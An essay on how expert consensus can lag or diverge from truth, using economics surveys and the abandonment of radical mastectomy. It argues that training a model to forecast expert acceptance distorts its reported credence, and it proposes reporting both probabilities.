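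A worse theory can also keep an early lead among experts. Akerlof and Michaillat's *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018) models a science in which tenured scientists hold one of two theories, never switch, and decide which younger scientists get tenure. Unbiased judges might reject 40% of candidates who hold the better theory and 50% of those who hold the worse one. If every judge instead has a 20% bias towards their own side, judges who hold the worse theory reject 48% of candidates who hold the better theory and only 40% of those who share their own. With these numbers, the better theory dies out if fewer than about 22% of tenured scientists hold it at the start.

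Better evidence can end the deadlock. In the model, the better theory prevails from any starting point if unbiased judges would reject 60% of candidates who hold the worse theory, instead of 50%. The model overstates the risk for economics if established economists change their minds.

### Three changes of expert opinion

The clearest of these three shifts is in medicine. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes in the armpit. Akerlof and Michaillat cite the operation as a practice that persisted too long. A randomized trial that began in 1971 found that women who had it lived no longer than those who had less drastic surgery, and by 1985 surgeons had largely abandoned it.

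Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez report the share of economists who agree without reservation that tax cuts or spending increases significantly stimulate an economy with unemployment. That share fell from 58% in 1990 to 41% in 2000, then rose to 47% in 2011 and 63% in the latest survey. Over the same period, the share who agree without reservation that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell steadily from 63% to 30%.

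The table scores an imaginary forecaster who gave both kinds of probability. Experts "accept" a claim if more than half agree without reservation.

| Claim | Credence that it is true | Brier score | Forecast that experts will accept it | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radical mastectomy saves more lives than simpler surgery (forecast in 1970) | 40% | 0.16 | 70% for 1985 | 0.49 |
| Fiscal policy significantly stimulates a weak economy (forecast in 1990) | 80% | No verdict | 60% for each later survey | 0.36, 0.36, 0.16 |
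| A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers (forecast in 1990) | 70% | No verdict | 60% for each later survey | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 |

For mastectomy, the trial settled both questions. If the 70% forecast of acceptance had been for 1971, before the trial had any results, it would probably have scored 0.09, although the claim was just as false then.

The fiscal policy forecast scores badly twice and then well, with no sign that the truth of the claim changed. The score also depends on what counts as acceptance and which experts are asked. If agreement with reservations counts, more than 80% of the economists accepted the claim in every survey, and the 60% forecast scores 0.16 each time. The World Economic Forum (2014) reported that 36 of 37 leading economists on a panel thought the 2009 US stimulus had reduced unemployment, while support in the wider surveys was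 still recovering.

Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the largest shifts, but they haven't tested this. Some of the change may come from differences in who answered. The latest survey moved from post to email, and the share of business economists fell from 19.5% to 13%. The earlier surveys also didn't report respondents' politics.

New research is a likely cause of the fall in agreement with the minimum wage claim, since the fall coincided with many studies that found little or no job loss. But Clemens and Strain's finding for large rises suggests that the claim may still hold for some rises and some workers. The surveys have shown three times whether experts accept the claim, so forecasts of acceptance can be scored, but there is still no agreed answer against which to score the probability that the claim is true.

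### What training on consensus would teach a model

If a developer rewards a model with a Brier score in which y is 1 when experts later accept the claim, the model does best by reporting c, the probability that experts will accept it, instead of p, the probability that it is true. The same happens with any reference that makes mistakes. If experts accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the model learns to report 75% when its evidence supports 90%, and 35% when its evidence supports 10%. It would never report a probability above 80% or below 30%, however strong the evidence.

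The distortion is worse where experts have reasons to favour a claim. Suppose they accept 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones on some subject. If a model's evidence gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, the model should report a 69% chance that experts will accept it (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6). A user who asked whether the policy works would hear that it probably does. The model could also score well without weighing the evidence, by learning which institutions fund the research and which side edits the journals. If economists consult the model, its forecasts could help bring about the consensus it predicts.

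*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a related target, in which researchers trained models to write research proposals resembling papers published later. The researchers acknowledge that their score rewards mainstream work and doesn't directly measure scientific correctness, so they also used expert ratings and tried out some of the proposals.

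Ordinary training has a similar weakness, because it rewards a model for predicting what people write. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that predicting what people write is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It suggests prompting a model to answer from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. That could remove the quirks of one school of economists, but not a mistake that every school shares.

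### Reporting both numbers

A simple remedy is for the model to give both probabilities, for example "90% that the policy raises employment, and 75% that most economists in the next survey will agree". Someone deciding whether to adopt the policy needs the first number, while the second is for anyone who wants to know whether economists will back it. The model could also give t and f, so a judge can check whether all four numbers fit the formula.

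A good record of forecasting whether experts will accept a claim doesn't show that a model's credence in the claim is accurate. One model might assign 90% credence to the claim that a policy works, and estimate that experts accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Another might assign 50% credence and estimate rates of 90% and 60%. Both forecasts of acceptance come to 75%, so they will always get the same score, although the models' credences differ widely. Rewarding only the forecast of acceptance therefore creates no incentive for an accurate credence. The credence needs its own training and tests, on claims that strong studies have settled.

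Narrower questions would help too. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, proposes a database in which scientists forecast specific results and then agree on whether each forecast came true. One of his examples is whether Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024, which is possible under one climate model but not under a rival model. Rogers admits that it is paradoxical to correct scientists' biases by consulting the same scientists, but counting tornadoes leaves less room for bias than judging a whole theory. Suppose experts accepted 95% of true claims of this kind and 5% of false ones. A 90% credence that a claim is true would then give an 86% forecast that experts will accept it, and a 2-point error in that forecast would change the implied credence by only about 2 points.
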